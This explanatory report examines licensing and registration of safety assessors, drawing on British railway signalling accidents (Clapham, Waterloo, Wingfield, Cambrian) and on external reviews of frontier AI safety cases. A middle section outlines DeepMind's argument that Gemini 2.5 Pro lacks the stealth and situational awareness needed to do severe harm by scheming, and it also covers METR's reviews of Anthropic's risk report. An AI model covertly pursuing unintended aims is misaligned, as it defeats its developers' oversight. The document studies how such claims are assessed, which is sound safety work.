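# Professional competence frameworks and licensing for assessors of safety-critical systems and frontier AI

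## What safety assessors do and how their competence can be vouched for

A safety assessor judges whether someone else's claim that a system is safe is justified. Railways, nuclear plants and weapons programmes use assessors because engineers who have spent years on a design are badly placed to find its flaws and usually have an interest in the outcome. An assessor's verdict can decide whether a system enters service, so buyers and regulators want some reason to trust the assessor. British engineering bodies provide this by licensing people for particular tasks, keeping registers of professionals, and publishing criteria that employers and clients can use to check a candidate. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have begun to open their safety claims to outside assessors, but nobody has yet set up comparable licences, registers or criteria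 for those assessors.

### The work of an independent safety assessor

British engineers call the role independent safety assessor, or ISA. The usual definition comes from the ISA Working Group, which four professional bodies support: the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), BCS (the Chartered Institute for IT), the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, and the Safety and Reliability Society. The group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013) defines the assessor as someone independent of everyone who designs, develops or operates the system, who judges whether the safety requirements are adequate for the planned use and whether the system satisfies them. The adequacy of the requirements is easier to neglect, but a train brake that meets its specification can still be dangerous if the specification was written for dry rails.

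The ISA Working Group's *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011) divides the job into five tasks: understand the scope and context, plan the assessment, gather evidence, form a judgement, and manage what follows from it. Assessors gather evidence by auditing whether the project followed its plans, reading its documents, and doing fresh analysis. Where the hazard is severe, they may also watch a test. They should not help to write the safety argument, since someone who has proposed a fix has a stake in it working. Under the ISA Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012), assessors should also separate fact and evidence from opinion when they report, and warn the people responsible for the system if a project rejects their verdict. UK railways must use an ISA for safety-critical work, while in several other industries this is only good practice.

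A real assessment that missed something illustrates the sequence. When Network Rail, which runs Britain's main rail infrastructure, fitted the Cambrian lines in Wales with in-cab signalling, its own standard required an ISA to review certain safety documents before they went to an approval panel. Lloyd's Register Rail was the ISA. One component was GEST, a server and screen that signallers use to enter temporary speed restrictions. GEST passes these to the radio block centre, the computer that sends each train its distance and speed limits.

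The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (2019) reconstructed the assessor's work in *Report 17/2019 Cambrian Coast line*. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, argued that GEST was safe enough for Wales because it had met its safety target on a French high-speed line and the changes made for Wales had not weakened it. The assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, had seen no full independent assessment of the French version, so it raised an observation in its most serious category and asked for one. Ansaldo STS replied that no product safety case existed because its French client, SNCF, had not required one. It sent SNCF's comments on a document covering the whole French signalling system instead. The assessor could have asked for more evidence or taken the matter to Network Rail's panel, but it closed the observation, reasoning that SNCF's review amounted to an independent assessment with nothing significant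 outstanding.

But SNCF had written those comments before the French line's signalling entered service, and the French design later changed so that the radio block centre stored speed restrictions in memory that survives a restart. The Welsh radio block centre lost them on a restart and relied on GEST to send them again, with a signaller checking on the screen that they had arrived. The same software process sent the restrictions and supplied the screen's data. On the night of 19 October 2017, the radio block centre restarted while that process was in a failed state. The restrictions were lost, but the screen showed all of them in place. The next morning, a train ran at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction meant to give people at a level crossing time to see trains coming.

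The investigators attributed only part of this to the assessor. Ansaldo STS had missed the flaw in its own hazard analysis, and Network Rail had not asked the ISA to examine GEST's requirements critically. But the investigators concluded that if the observation had stayed open, the panel would have seen the departure from normal process more clearly and might have demanded more. According to the *Recommendation Status Report* (2023), Network Rail has since reported completing the recommended changes, which included specifying the role of independent assessment bodies. The case is awkward for anyone designing a credential because Lloyd's Register Rail knew what to ask for but accepted a weak answer.

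### What a frontier AI safety case claims

The documents in the Cambrian assessment formed part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists cars that use machine learning, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that have adopted safety cases. AI developers have now adopted them too.

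Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit example for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The claim is that the model lacks the ability to do severe harm in this way, which spares Google DeepMind the harder job of proving that the model's aims are good. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out the argument's two premises. To do severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and some awareness of its own situation. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. Writing H for the ability to do severe harm, S for stealth and A for awareness, the skeleton is:

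H → (S ∧ A)
¬S ∨ ¬A
therefore ¬H

That much is valid, so everything turns on the premises, and no measurement settles either of them.

Google DeepMind supported its claim that harm requires stealth by pointing to human employees, whom ordinary oversight has mostly kept from sabotaging their companies. Barrett and colleagues countered with two accidents that involved no stealth, only a privileged channel and a failed check. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released bad code and lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of stray orders. The objection is good but not decisive, because a deliberate saboteur may face obstacles that don't prevent accidents. Knight's loss also falls below the $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm, which the reviewers had to choose themselves because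 the safety case did not define the term.

The evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks these abilities comes from a set of test tasks. The reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show the abilities on those tasks, and only weak support for the claim that it lacks them in deployment. They left point estimates out of their main text because the likelihoods were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Six people spent about four person-months on the review, and some of them had never worked on safety cases before.

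Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is similar. Its headings form a chain of claims: the models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and catastrophic harm from one hidden kind is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The European specification for the Cambrian railway signalling set a tolerable rate of one dangerous failure in a billion hours. That figure covers random failures, and meeting it would not have exposed a design mistake like the one in GEST, so railway assessors need judgement too. But they start from a number and a prescribed development process, while an assessor of a frontier model starts from verbal estimates such as "unlikely".

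METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments, and its reviews show that an assessor can agree with a conclusion even when the evidence offered for it is weak. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR judged the evidence inadequate, in part because Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. It still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that arrived later, including METR's own tests. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR again agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

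Outside readers cannot fully retrace these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings. Anthropic also held a veto over the publication of another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it neither used the veto nor redacted anything. Readers who cannot check the reasoning have to trust the assessor, and a credential would give them a basis for that trust.

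### Competence and the credentials that attest to it

Competence is the demonstrated ability to do a stated task to a stated standard. An employer or client can check it directly or rely on someone else's statement about it. These statements differ more than their names suggest. Registration means that a professional body has reviewed a person against a general standard and added them to its list, usually with the right to a title such as Chartered Engineer. Certification of persons is a certifying body's formal statement that a named person meets a defined standard. A licence permits a named person to do a named kind of work, and the law or a client may require one. Accreditation formally confirms that an organisation, rather than a person, is competent to certify, inspect or test.

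Terms such as certification and registration are used inconsistently. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes professional certification mainly as a chance for people to build expertise, and registration as a review of the expertise they already have. Real schemes also combine different forms of recognition. IECEx (2024), the international certification system for equipment in explosive atmospheres, appoints its own assessors, binds them to a code of conduct and sets rules for maintaining their competence, so appointment works rather like both a certificate and a permit.

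| Way of vouching | Who receives it | Who vouches | For what | Does lacking it bar the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct check of competence | A person or team | The employer or client | One role or one assessment | No general bar, but the client can refuse the candidate |
| Registration | A person | A professional body | A general professional standard | Usually not, except in regulated professions such as dentistry |
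| Certification of persons | A person | A certifying body | A defined standard | Not unless a law or client demands it |
| Licence | A person | A licensing body | One named kind of work | Yes, where the law or the client requires the licence |
| Accreditation | An organisation | An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain | Certifying, inspecting or testing | In some industries |

Requiring a credential to do safety assessment keeps out incompetent people, but also competent people who lack the credential. Britain has no general requirement of this kind for individual assessors. The ISA Working Group wrote in 2011 that there was no central list of independent safety assessors (ISAs) and no single route to becoming one. Its code does not require membership of a professional body, though it expects a team's leader to typically be a Chartered Engineer or equivalent.

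### Five positions and where they part

Frontier AI could license assessors for specific tasks, as railway signalling does in Britain, because competence in one task does not transfer well to another. Someone who audits safety plans well may not know whether a test for stealth measures stealth. Another option is to register professionals against a broader standard. BCS has called for this in AI assurance, which involves measuring, evaluating and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. The UK government is working towards a certification or registration scheme.

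The ISA Working Group's approach is to check each appointment against published criteria, which leaves the decision with the buyer. Its procurement guidance treats that decision as a safety responsibility in its own right, since a poor assessor, or a contract too narrow for a proper assessment, can leave a system less safe. Another approach is to approve the organisation, as the Standards Council of Canada (2021) does for railway assessors under the international standard for inspection bodies. The argument for approving organisations is that an assessment may need a team, since the British code considers it unlikely that one individual could assess a whole complex system. Accreditation of this sort usually includes a check on the individuals as well, so the two approaches can be combined.

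The remaining position is to require no credential yet. The UK government is interested in a profession, but it also gives some of the reasons for waiting. It thinks that setting up a regulated body and a professional standard at once may be premature, and it warns that certifying assurance processes could imply a consensus that does not exist.

Much of the disagreement is about whether there is enough settled knowledge to examine assessors on. An examiner in railway signalling can draw on European standards that prescribe how to derive safety requirements and trace hazards. Technical standards for AI are still developing, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Some of the work can clearly be examined without a mature science of AI. For example, METR found that Anthropic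 had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and Barrett and colleagues found undefined terms and missing steps in the Gemini argument. It is harder to examine assessors on how far a result on a test task carries over to deployment, and much of the Gemini argument depended on that.

It is also unclear whether credentials predict good judgement. The ISA Working Group calls training a useful indicator of competence but not sufficient on its own. In its framework, the group classes making a judgement and resisting inappropriate influence as behaviour, and notes that buyers do not usually specify behaviour when they procure an assessor. Buyers therefore do not usually ask about the quality that mattered when Lloyd's Register Rail closed its observation. That incident shows that knowing the method is not enough, though a single case cannot show how often well-qualified assessors go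 wrong.

The last dispute is over whether anyone could, in practice, staff a scheme and keep it current. British assurance firms told the government that they struggle to find people who know machine learning, law, governance and standards, and they train auditors in-house because there are few useful courses. Reviewers also have to trade thoroughness against speed. Jurkovic and colleagues, who worked only from Anthropic's internal report, described their own review as relatively lightweight. The material that assessors must know also keeps changing. Anthropic's August report lists thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons that have both changed since its previous report, so an examination based on the old ones would already need revising. For now, the people best able to write that examination would largely be the same people who have to take it.

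## Licensing a person for one kind of work, as railway signalling does

People who work on Britain's railway signals hold licences for particular jobs, such as designing or testing circuits. Someone licensed for one job must apply again to do another. The Institution of Railway Signal Engineers (IRSE), their professional body, issues the licences. It began the scheme in 1994 in response to a collision near Clapham Junction in London that killed 35 people.

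### The Clapham Junction collision

On the morning of 12 December 1988, a crowded commuter train ran into the back of another that had stopped in a cutting just south of Clapham Junction station. It then struck an empty train coming the other way. Anthony Hidden, a barrister, led the public inquiry, and his report, *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989), traced the signal failure to a loose wire.

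The signal behind the stopped train should have turned red. It was controlled by relays, which are electrically operated switches, including one that detected trains on the track ahead. While altering the wiring, a technician had disconnected one end of an old wire from a relay but left the other end attached to its fuse. The loose end touched the relay's metal again, and current bypassed the relay that detected trains. The next driver therefore saw a signal to proceed.

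Hidden heard 122 witnesses and criticised much more than one technician's work. *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's report on a later accident, summarises his criticisms: working practices had slipped to dangerous standards, drawings did not accurately show the work to be done, and testing fell short of the standards that British Rail, the state railway, had set for itself. In his chapter on testing, Hidden called it "the last defence". One simple test is a wire count, in which someone counts the wires on each terminal and compares the number with the drawings. A wire left on a fuse by mistake shows up as one too many. Hidden recommended that British Rail make wire counts routine and assign them to someone who had not done the wiring.

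Hidden wanted British Rail to explain a new national testing instruction to its workforce, with workshops where necessary, and then to audit whether people followed it. In some parts of the railway, people worked for weeks without a day off, and RAIB's *Report 15/2017* (2017) lists that culture among the causes of the collision. Hidden also recommended that British Rail monitor overtime so that nobody worked excessive hours.

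A licence can show that a tester knows how to count wires, but it can't correct the drawings or give the tester time off. The railway changed all three after Clapham, so nobody can credit later improvements in safety to licensing alone.

According to Rail Engineer's *Assuring competency*, the inquiry recommended an independent scheme to certify signalling and telecoms staff, which led to IRSE's scheme. The article's author calls the scheme excellent, but he also edits IRSE's magazine.

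### Why the licences are so narrow

UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) lists 51 licence categories, from Point Fitter to Senior Engineering Manager. By title, about a quarter of them are for people who test or verify work. Signalling needs several kinds of tester because there are several ways for an installation to be wrong, and Network Rail's process divides the work between them:

- A verification tester compares the installed relays and wires with the design drawings by eye.
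- A functional tester checks that they operate electrically as the drawings require.
- A principles tester relies on knowledge of how signalling ought to behave, and so has a chance of catching a mistake in the drawings themselves.

A different person or team must do each of these tasks, so that one person's misunderstanding does not pass through every check. Someone can be meticulous at comparing wires with a drawing and not know whether the drawing is safe. A client could not tell from a general title such as Chartered Engineer which of the two jobs its holder can do. The best argument for task-specific licences is that they show clients whether the holder can do the job they need done.

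Of the testers, the principles tester comes closest to an independent safety assessor (ISA), because neither can simply take the specification as correct.

### How an applicant gets a licence

IRSE's *Licence prerequisites* requires applicants in a few categories to hold, or have held, another licence. A Signalling Design Verifier must currently hold a design licence that matches the designs they will check. A Tester in Charge, who runs the whole testing operation, must hold or have held a licence in functional, electronic or principles testing. Signalling Principles Tester is not among these categories, so an experienced functional tester who wants that licence can go straight to the checklist.

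The competence assessment checklist sets out the skills and background knowledge needed for one category. On every page, the applicant writes a personal statement of how they meet the criteria, saying what they did, where and when. IRSE tells applicants to write about "practice not theory" and to attach evidence such as photographs or work plans. A principles tester might describe a night spent testing routes from a signaller's control panel, what went wrong, and how they found the cause.

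The applicant also needs a logbook of training, qualifications and experience. IRSE's *Licensing Scheme Logbook and Professional Development Record* requires licence holders to have their entries verified at least once a year by someone in a position to know whether they are accurate. Anyone who falsifies an entry may lose their licence.

An assessing agency, a company that IRSE has approved for that category, then assesses the applicant. One assessor watches the applicant do the work, either on the job or in a simulation or training school, and asks what they would do in other circumstances. A different assessor then interviews the applicant about the logbook and the first assessor's findings. IRSE provides simple sample questions, such as one about the applicant's responsibilities on a particular job. Both assessors write up their conclusions against the checklist criteria.

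The agency sends the file to IRSE, where a separate authoriser reviews it and decides whether to award the licence, usually within 15 working days. This gives some protection against an agency that passes everyone, but the authoriser works from the file and does not see the applicant at work. The separation is also weaker if the applicant's employer is an approved agency, because it may carry out both assessments itself, and an employer with a testing job to fill has a reason to be generous.

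The licence lasts ten years, provided an assessor confirms after five that the holder is still gaining relevant experience. After ten years, the holder goes through a full assessment again, this time in one stage.

### What a licence holder owes, and how to lose a licence

Licence holders accept personal duties that continue after the assessment. They may do only work they believe they are competent to do, unless they have a suitable mentor. If they see an unsafe situation developing, they must tell a superior or the client at once. If someone presses them to carry on regardless, they should write to the employer or client with the facts and send a copy to IRSE's licensing registrar, who must bring it to the licensing committee. This goes further than the British code for ISAs, because the warning also reaches a body outside the project.

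Employers, clients, infrastructure managers and others can complain about a licence holder. According to IRSE's *Licensing*, a complaint can lead to an endorsement on the licence, further training or, in the worst cases, revocation. IRSE can also suspend a licence while it investigates. Because each licence covers a particular kind of work, IRSE can withdraw one category and leave the holder free to do other work. A complaint normally disappears from public records after five years.

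The logbook includes a specimen complaint that shows how severe penalties are meant to be. In it, a verification tester fails to complete a final wire count, and loose, uninsulated wires remain in an equipment room after the system goes back into service. The fault closely resembles the one at Clapham. IRSE upholds the complaint and orders refresher training and supervision, but the tester keeps the licence. That may well be sensible, since people who fear losing their livelihood are less likely to report mistakes. But it means a licence doesn't prove a clean record, so a careful client should ask to see the logbook too.

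### Who checks IRSE, and who requires its licences

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredits IRSE to ISO/IEC 17024, the international standard for bodies that certify people. The UKAS schedule lists the version of the licensing standard that IRSE must apply, along with the current competence standard for each category. UKAS checks IRSE, which approves the agencies that assess signal engineers applying for licences.

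Strictly, IRSE certifies people, and its certificate works as a licence because Network Rail, which owns the track, requires it. Network Rail has required its own staff and its contractors to hold one since March 2004, ten years after the scheme began. Its *Specification for Application of the IRSE Licensing Scheme* (2020) applies to anyone responsible for designing, installing, testing, maintaining, finding faults in or managing the engineering of its signalling. The requirement did not need an Act of Parliament because Network Rail controls access to nearly all of the work.

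The requirement has two exceptions. People working towards a licence may do the job under a mentor who holds a relevant licence and takes responsibility for their work. Network Rail's *Competence Standard Module* (2023) also exempts people whose employer can demonstrate "fundamental equivalence" through another system of assuring competence. The second exception prevents IRSE from having a monopoly on deciding who is competent. However, somebody at Network Rail then has to judge whether an employer's own system is as good, and the employer has an obvious interest in having it accepted.

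An IRSE licence is also only partly recognised abroad. In Australia, RIW's *National Signalling Assessment Framework* treats it as evidence of underpinning knowledge. The holder must still pass a separate assessment against an Australian standard, and may need a further endorsement for the rules of a particular network. Competence in even one signalling task seems to carry over only partly to another railway.

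*Rail Engineer* argues for assessing individuals by pointing to what can happen without it. English landlords must have their electrical wiring inspected every five years, and the government suggests using electricians from registered schemes. The two main schemes assess one "qualified supervisor" at each firm, who is supposed to oversee everyone else. *E&T*, the IET's magazine, found overworked supervisors and some inspectors who completed the paperwork without entering the property. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't isolate the effect of licensing, because electrical inspectors compete on price for small jobs in private homes, while signalling testers work for a single client that can bar them from its work.

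### Waterloo: a licensed tester who redesigned the wiring

In August 2017, Network Rail was extending platforms at London Waterloo station and testing altered signalling while part of the station stayed open. The work involved a set of points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. These points had three pairs of moving ends, labelled A, B and C, and electrical circuits indicated to the signalling system whether each pair was in position. Testers could imitate those circuits from a test desk, a panel of switches, without moving the points.

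Two months earlier, engineers had given the C ends a separate circuit. Nobody updated the test desk, so it could no longer simulate C. On 13 August, a principles tester noticed that the C ends were missing from the signaller's display and telephoned a functional tester in the relay room for a solution. The functional tester devised a fix in which four extra wires joined the C circuit to the circuit for A and B, and the display looked right again. He said that an installer had fitted the wires, but RAIB concluded that he had probably fitted them himself. He did not record them because he expected someone to remove them with the rest of the test wiring.

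They were still in place when trains returned. With the circuits joined, a correct reading from C could make the signalling treat A and B as correctly set too. Early on 15 August, testers tried to move the points across and back, but the C ends were secured and did not move. As A and B began to return, the false reading cut the power to their motor and left them halfway. A few hours later, a passenger train leaving on a green signal ran onto the A and B points and hit a stationary engineering train at 13 mph. No one reported an injury.

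RAIB's report gives the licensing position of most of the people whose actions mattered:

| Person | Part in the accident | IRSE licence |
|---|---|---|
| Functional tester | Designed the unrecorded wiring and probably fitted it | Held testing licences, first obtained in 2003 and 2004, but none for this design work |
| Tester in charge | Assumed that others would secure the A and B ends, as the test plan required | Expired, but Network Rail's procedures let him continue while he worked towards renewal |
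| Design contractor's responsible engineer | Approved the test desk but did not keep it in step with later changes | Held design licences, though Network Rail did not require particular ones for the role |
| Network Rail's project engineer | Accepted the test desk without a process for updating it | Held design licences, though Network Rail did not require particular ones for the role |
| Principles tester | Asked for a solution and confirmed that the display looked right | RAIB does not say |

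RAIB concluded that the people involved in the accident had departed from processes in which they had been assessed as competent.

A defender of licensing can reply that the scheme identified what the functional tester could do, and that he went wrong by doing work outside his licences. He had no licence to redesign the wiring, and the rules separated design, installation and testing to prevent this. He could safely have used registered temporary wires, which testers must count back in before trains run, or logged the problem so that the tester in charge could send it to the designers.

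That reply is right about the rules but too lenient about the scheme, because being able to do a task includes knowing where it ends. RAIB found that the tester poorly understood how testing fits together with design and installation, and did not fully understand why testers should use only registered wires. These were gaps in his knowledge of his own job, and he had held the relevant licences for well over a decade.

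Testing licences cover a broad range of work, so employers add a certificate of competency that lists the specific activities a person may carry out, usually renewing it every two years. An earlier warning came in 2012, when the tester lost his certificate for functional and verification testing after he signed off a test as complete because somebody had assured him it would be. His next employer, OSL Rail, wrote a development plan that mentioned his "soft skills", but the plan's methods and the mentors' comments covered only technical skills. He regained the certificate in 2014. The process for withdrawing and restoring certificates had worked as designed, but it hadn't addressed the problem that led to the withdrawal.

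RAIB recommended that Network Rail improve signalling staff's attitudes and deepen their understanding, and expected IRSE to contribute. *RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2022), a letter from the rail regulator to RAIB, listed this recommendation and two others as implemented by March 2022.

### Wingfield: a compulsory licence that nobody asked for

Seven months after that letter, on 26 October 2022, a train travelling at 100 mph near South Wingfield in Derbyshire came to an unexpected red signal and ran about 760 metres past it. The same signal showed yellow as the next train approached, and that train went past it. Its driver was going slowly because a signaller had warned of trouble ahead, and stopped about 75 metres behind the first train.

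RAIB's *Two trains in the same signal section at South Wingfield, Derbyshire* (2023) reports that a crew had disconnected the signal's cable overnight so that a machine could clean the stones under the track, and had then reconnected it with the wires for red and yellow crossed. Three testers were there to catch such errors. They could not get the signal to show yellow, and they left out test steps that would have checked each colour. One of them had reconnected the cable and then took a large part in testing it, although his employer had authorised him to do that kind of test only under supervision.

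Only one of the three testers held the licence that Network Rail had required for over 18 years. All three had a certificate for this type of testing and an authority to work from their employers. The project team checked those documents, but no one asked about the missing licences. Many testers employed by contractors were then working under the exception for people with mentors, some for a long time. However, the two unlicensed testers at Wingfield had no mentor for this purpose.

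RAIB classed the missing licences at Wingfield as an observation, its term for a safety issue that did not cause the event, and gave more weight to time pressure, the lead tester's workload and the lack of checks on contractors. The case is therefore not proof that licences prevent accidents, and Waterloo shows that a licensed tester can skip the process too. Wingfield does show that a compulsory licence can become optional in practice when a client accepts other paperwork in its place.

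A later letter from the regulator, *RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2024), records that Bridgeway Consulting, which employed two of the testers, set out to license all of its signalling staff. Its preferred assessing agencies, Siemens and Alstom, did not have enough staff to do the assessments in time, so Bridgeway used a training company that had only recently gained IRSE's approval. By October 2024 every member of the team had a licence. Network Rail meanwhile began to review how it managed mentoring and whether people were effectively using the complaints process, which can remove unsafe testers only if their clients and colleagues are prepared to use it.

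Network Rail also has a knowledge test for signal maintenance testers, with 30 closed-book questions on signalling principles and a pass mark of 80%. A candidate who gets either of two mandatory questions wrong fails. A written test is cheaper than observation and easier to apply consistently, but the Wingfield testers' failings were mostly not gaps in knowledge. RAIB noted that all three had been assessed and knew what to do.

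Incident counts alone do not show how much licences help. Network Rail recorded 379 events connected with signal maintenance testing between 2007 and 2022, of which 81 involved wiring or cables. RAIB's account of them does not say how many tests went well or how many of the testers had licences, so no one can compare the error rates of licensed and unlicensed testers from these figures. In RAIB's *Report 11/2023* (2023), the chief inspector linked Wingfield with Waterloo and with a 2021 derailment at Dalwhinnie in Scotland, because in each case someone introduced a wiring fault and testing failed to find it. The same thing had happened at Clapham, and by the time of the report the licensing scheme was nearly 30 years old.

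### From testing wires to judging a safety argument

None of the 51 licence categories is for a person who judges a whole safety case. Most are for people who do defined work or check it against something definite. A verification tester, for example, checks whether the wiring matches a drawing, and another tester can repeat the check the same night. An ISA has to decide whether evidence is good enough, often with no agreed reference, and may not learn for years whether the decision was right. On the Cambrian lines, the assessor accepted weak evidence about the speed-restriction server, and this did no visible harm until a computer restarted at the wrong moment.

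This makes the workplace assessment hard to copy. An assessor can watch someone count wires in an hour or two, but the important moment in a safety assessment may be a single decision, months into a project, to close a question. The interview looks more useful, because an interviewer could pick one closed question from the candidate's logbook and ask what the evidence covered and why it was sufficient. Asking the Cambrian assessor this might have revealed that the French railway's comments predated the final French design. But the interviewer would need better judgement than the candidate. Bridgeway's search for an agency suggests that assessors can be scarce even in a trade with decades of licensing, and frontier AI would start with far fewer.

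When work is divided into licensed tasks, someone must also be responsible for coordinating them. At Waterloo, one company designed the changes to the signalling and another designed the test desk, and each thought that the other, or the engineer between them, was keeping the two designs consistent. The test plan required the points to be secured, but nobody was named to do it. Network Rail had a detailed process for coordinating designs between projects but none for doing so within a single project, where it relied on the expertise of staff. Stricter licensing of each specialist would not have filled these gaps.

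The scheme partly addresses this through its management categories and the Tester in Charge, who is responsible for the whole test plan. These licences are the closest to what a safety assessor needs, because a safety case also depends on whether separate pieces of evidence fit together. However, a client learns less from a checklist of observed tasks for these licences than for the others, because the skill is largely in noticing what nobody has been asked to do.

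## Registering professionals, and the British plan for AI assurance

A professional register covers more than a railway signalling licence, which is for one kind of work. It also covers how engineers lead other people, whether they behave ethically and whether they know when to ask for help. The Engineering Council, which regulates the UK engineering profession, sets the standards for one such register. The British government wants to create something similar for people who check AI systems.

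### The case for a broad register

The licensed tester at Waterloo went wrong by taking on design work that he was not licensed to do. A broader standard can cover that kind of judgement directly. Under the Engineering Council's *UK Standard for Professional Engineering Competence and Commitment Contextualised for Higher-Risk Buildings* (2025), competence includes making professional judgements and being aware of the limits of one's own ability, and an ISA needs both.

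A broad standard may also stay useful for longer. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the government unit now called the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTAU), examines certification in fields such as aviation, cybersecurity and medical devices. One of its lessons is that the more detailed a certification is, the shorter its useful life may be. RTAU was discussing products that keep changing, but the point also applies to people. An assessor who can notice a missing step in an argument should be able to use that skill for a whole career, but skill at drawing hidden abilities out of this year's AI models may be of little use on next year's.

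Registration also stays with people when they change jobs, and it gives someone other than their employer the power to discipline them. The drawback is that a general title doesn't show what work a person is competent to do, since a Chartered Engineer may have spent thirty years on bridges. Supporters can reply that clients have to match people to jobs anyway, and that a register at least screens out anyone who has never satisfied their peers. Leaving the matching to clients works less well in AI, where many of them cannot judge the work themselves.

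### How an engineer joins the register

The Engineering Council sets the standard and licenses engineering institutions to assess people against it. An institution must satisfy the council's board that it can do this competently and regulate its members' conduct. The IET and the Institution of Mechanical Engineers are among the licensed institutions. Unlike the licences in signalling, these allow an institution to register people and don't entitle anyone to do a particular job.

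There are three main titles. Engineering Technicians apply proven techniques to practical problems. Incorporated Engineers manage and apply current technology, and may design or operate it. Chartered Engineers use new or existing technology to solve problems, and may be accountable for complex systems that carry significant risk.

Under the general standard, UK-SPEC, applicants for all three titles must show competence in the same five areas, though at different depths:

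- knowledge and understanding
- design, development and solving engineering problems
- responsibility, management and leadership
- communication and interpersonal skills
- professional commitment, which includes ethics, safety and keeping one's knowledge up to date

More than half of this list is not narrowly technical. That suits safety assessors, who may have to tell a project team that its argument has failed and stand by that judgement under pressure.

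Applicants for Chartered Engineer status normally have an accredited master's degree or the equivalent. There is no minimum age or fixed period of practice. Applicants without the degree can demonstrate their knowledge in other ways, such as by writing a technical report based on their experience. AI assurance would need a similar route because firms train so many of their auditors themselves.

The applicant puts together a portfolio of qualifications, responsibilities and past work, along with a plan for future development. Supervisors or mentors should verify the record. Registered engineers trained for the task by the institution review the portfolio. A panel then interviews the applicant and makes a recommendation to a committee of the institution, which decides.

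IRSE's assessors watch applicants work, but registration doesn't require this, so a register provides weaker evidence that someone can carry out a task correctly on a given occasion. This matters less for safety assessors, whose work is easier to judge by interview than by observation, although applicants choose which projects to present.

Registered engineers must pay an annual fee, remain members of an institution, follow its code of conduct, and plan and record their continuing professional development. Because the title depends on membership, an engineer expelled for misconduct can also lose the title.

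Only people on the register may call themselves Chartered Engineers, but most engineering work in Britain is open to anyone, so someone who fails the review or never applies can usually do the same job under a different title. According to the Engineering Council, some clients' contracts require firms to employ registered engineers. A few AI companies could likewise require assessors to register before getting access to frontier models, as Network Rail requires licences for work on its signalling, but the assessors would be judging those companies' own claims.

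### Higher-risk buildings: when the general title was not enough

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The government commissioned Dame Judith Hackitt to review building regulations and fire safety. She found that the industry had no consistent way of assuring the competence of people who worked on higher-risk buildings, which are mainly tall residential blocks, and called this a major flaw in the system. Two industry reports, a British code of practice and the Building Safety Act 2022 followed. The Engineering Council published the first edition of its standard for these buildings in April 2025.

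The Act requires those responsible for a higher-risk building to appoint competent people. Evidence of their competence belongs in the building's safety case, which the owners must present at set points in the approval process and maintain for as long as the building stands. Joining the new register is one way to provide that evidence, but the law does not require any particular credential.

The new standard keeps the five areas of UK-SPEC and adds criteria specific to these buildings. Applicants must understand the building as a single system, including how its technical parts affect one another and the safety of the people inside. They must also understand how design choices affect how a building performs in a fire. If their role requires it, they must be able to apply knowledge of fire science and how people behave when escaping. Separate annexes cover fire engineering, structures, building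 services and facades, and applicants can choose to be assessed against the core standard, an annex, or a combination.

A Chartered Engineer who wants to join this register has to go through another professional review. In effect, the Engineering Council has accepted that its general title is not sufficient evidence of competence for work on these buildings. Registration is more specific than that title, but less specific than the narrow licences used in railway signalling. An annex covers a whole discipline, and applicants need to meet only "a substantial proportion" of the building-specific criteria, depending on their role, so two people with the same title may have demonstrated rather different competences.

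The bigger change is that registrants must show competence in all five areas again at least every five years. They may reuse old evidence of their underlying knowledge, but evidence of current competence must date from after their last assessment. The institution interviews anyone whose portfolio only marginally meets the standard. It also interviews a proportion of those whose portfolios are complete, and doesn't tell anyone which group they are in. This makes it harder to pass on paperwork alone. Full reassessment is also twice as frequent as under IRSE's scheme.

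An engineer who does not renew their registration loses their place on the higher-risk buildings register but remains a Chartered Engineer if they were one before. A client who checks only for the Chartered Engineer title could miss that the registration has lapsed.

The whole arrangement could work for frontier AI: a general standard, an extra review for a dangerous setting, and a legal duty to appoint competent people without specifying how they prove their competence. But the five-year cycle would be much too slow, given how quickly Anthropic's risk thresholds have changed.

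The Engineering Council is revising UK-SPEC. It held six workshops in 2025, and its *Standards Review 2026* (2025) lists their themes, including "Safe, Secure, Resilient Systems" and "Systems and Critical Thinking". None of the six titles mentions AI. Drafting began in August, according to the council's *Standards Review 2026* (2026), with one working group each for UK-SPEC, the learning outcomes expected of courses, and the registration rules. The council plans a public consultation for early 2027 and has not yet approved any changes.

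### Three routes for AI assurance

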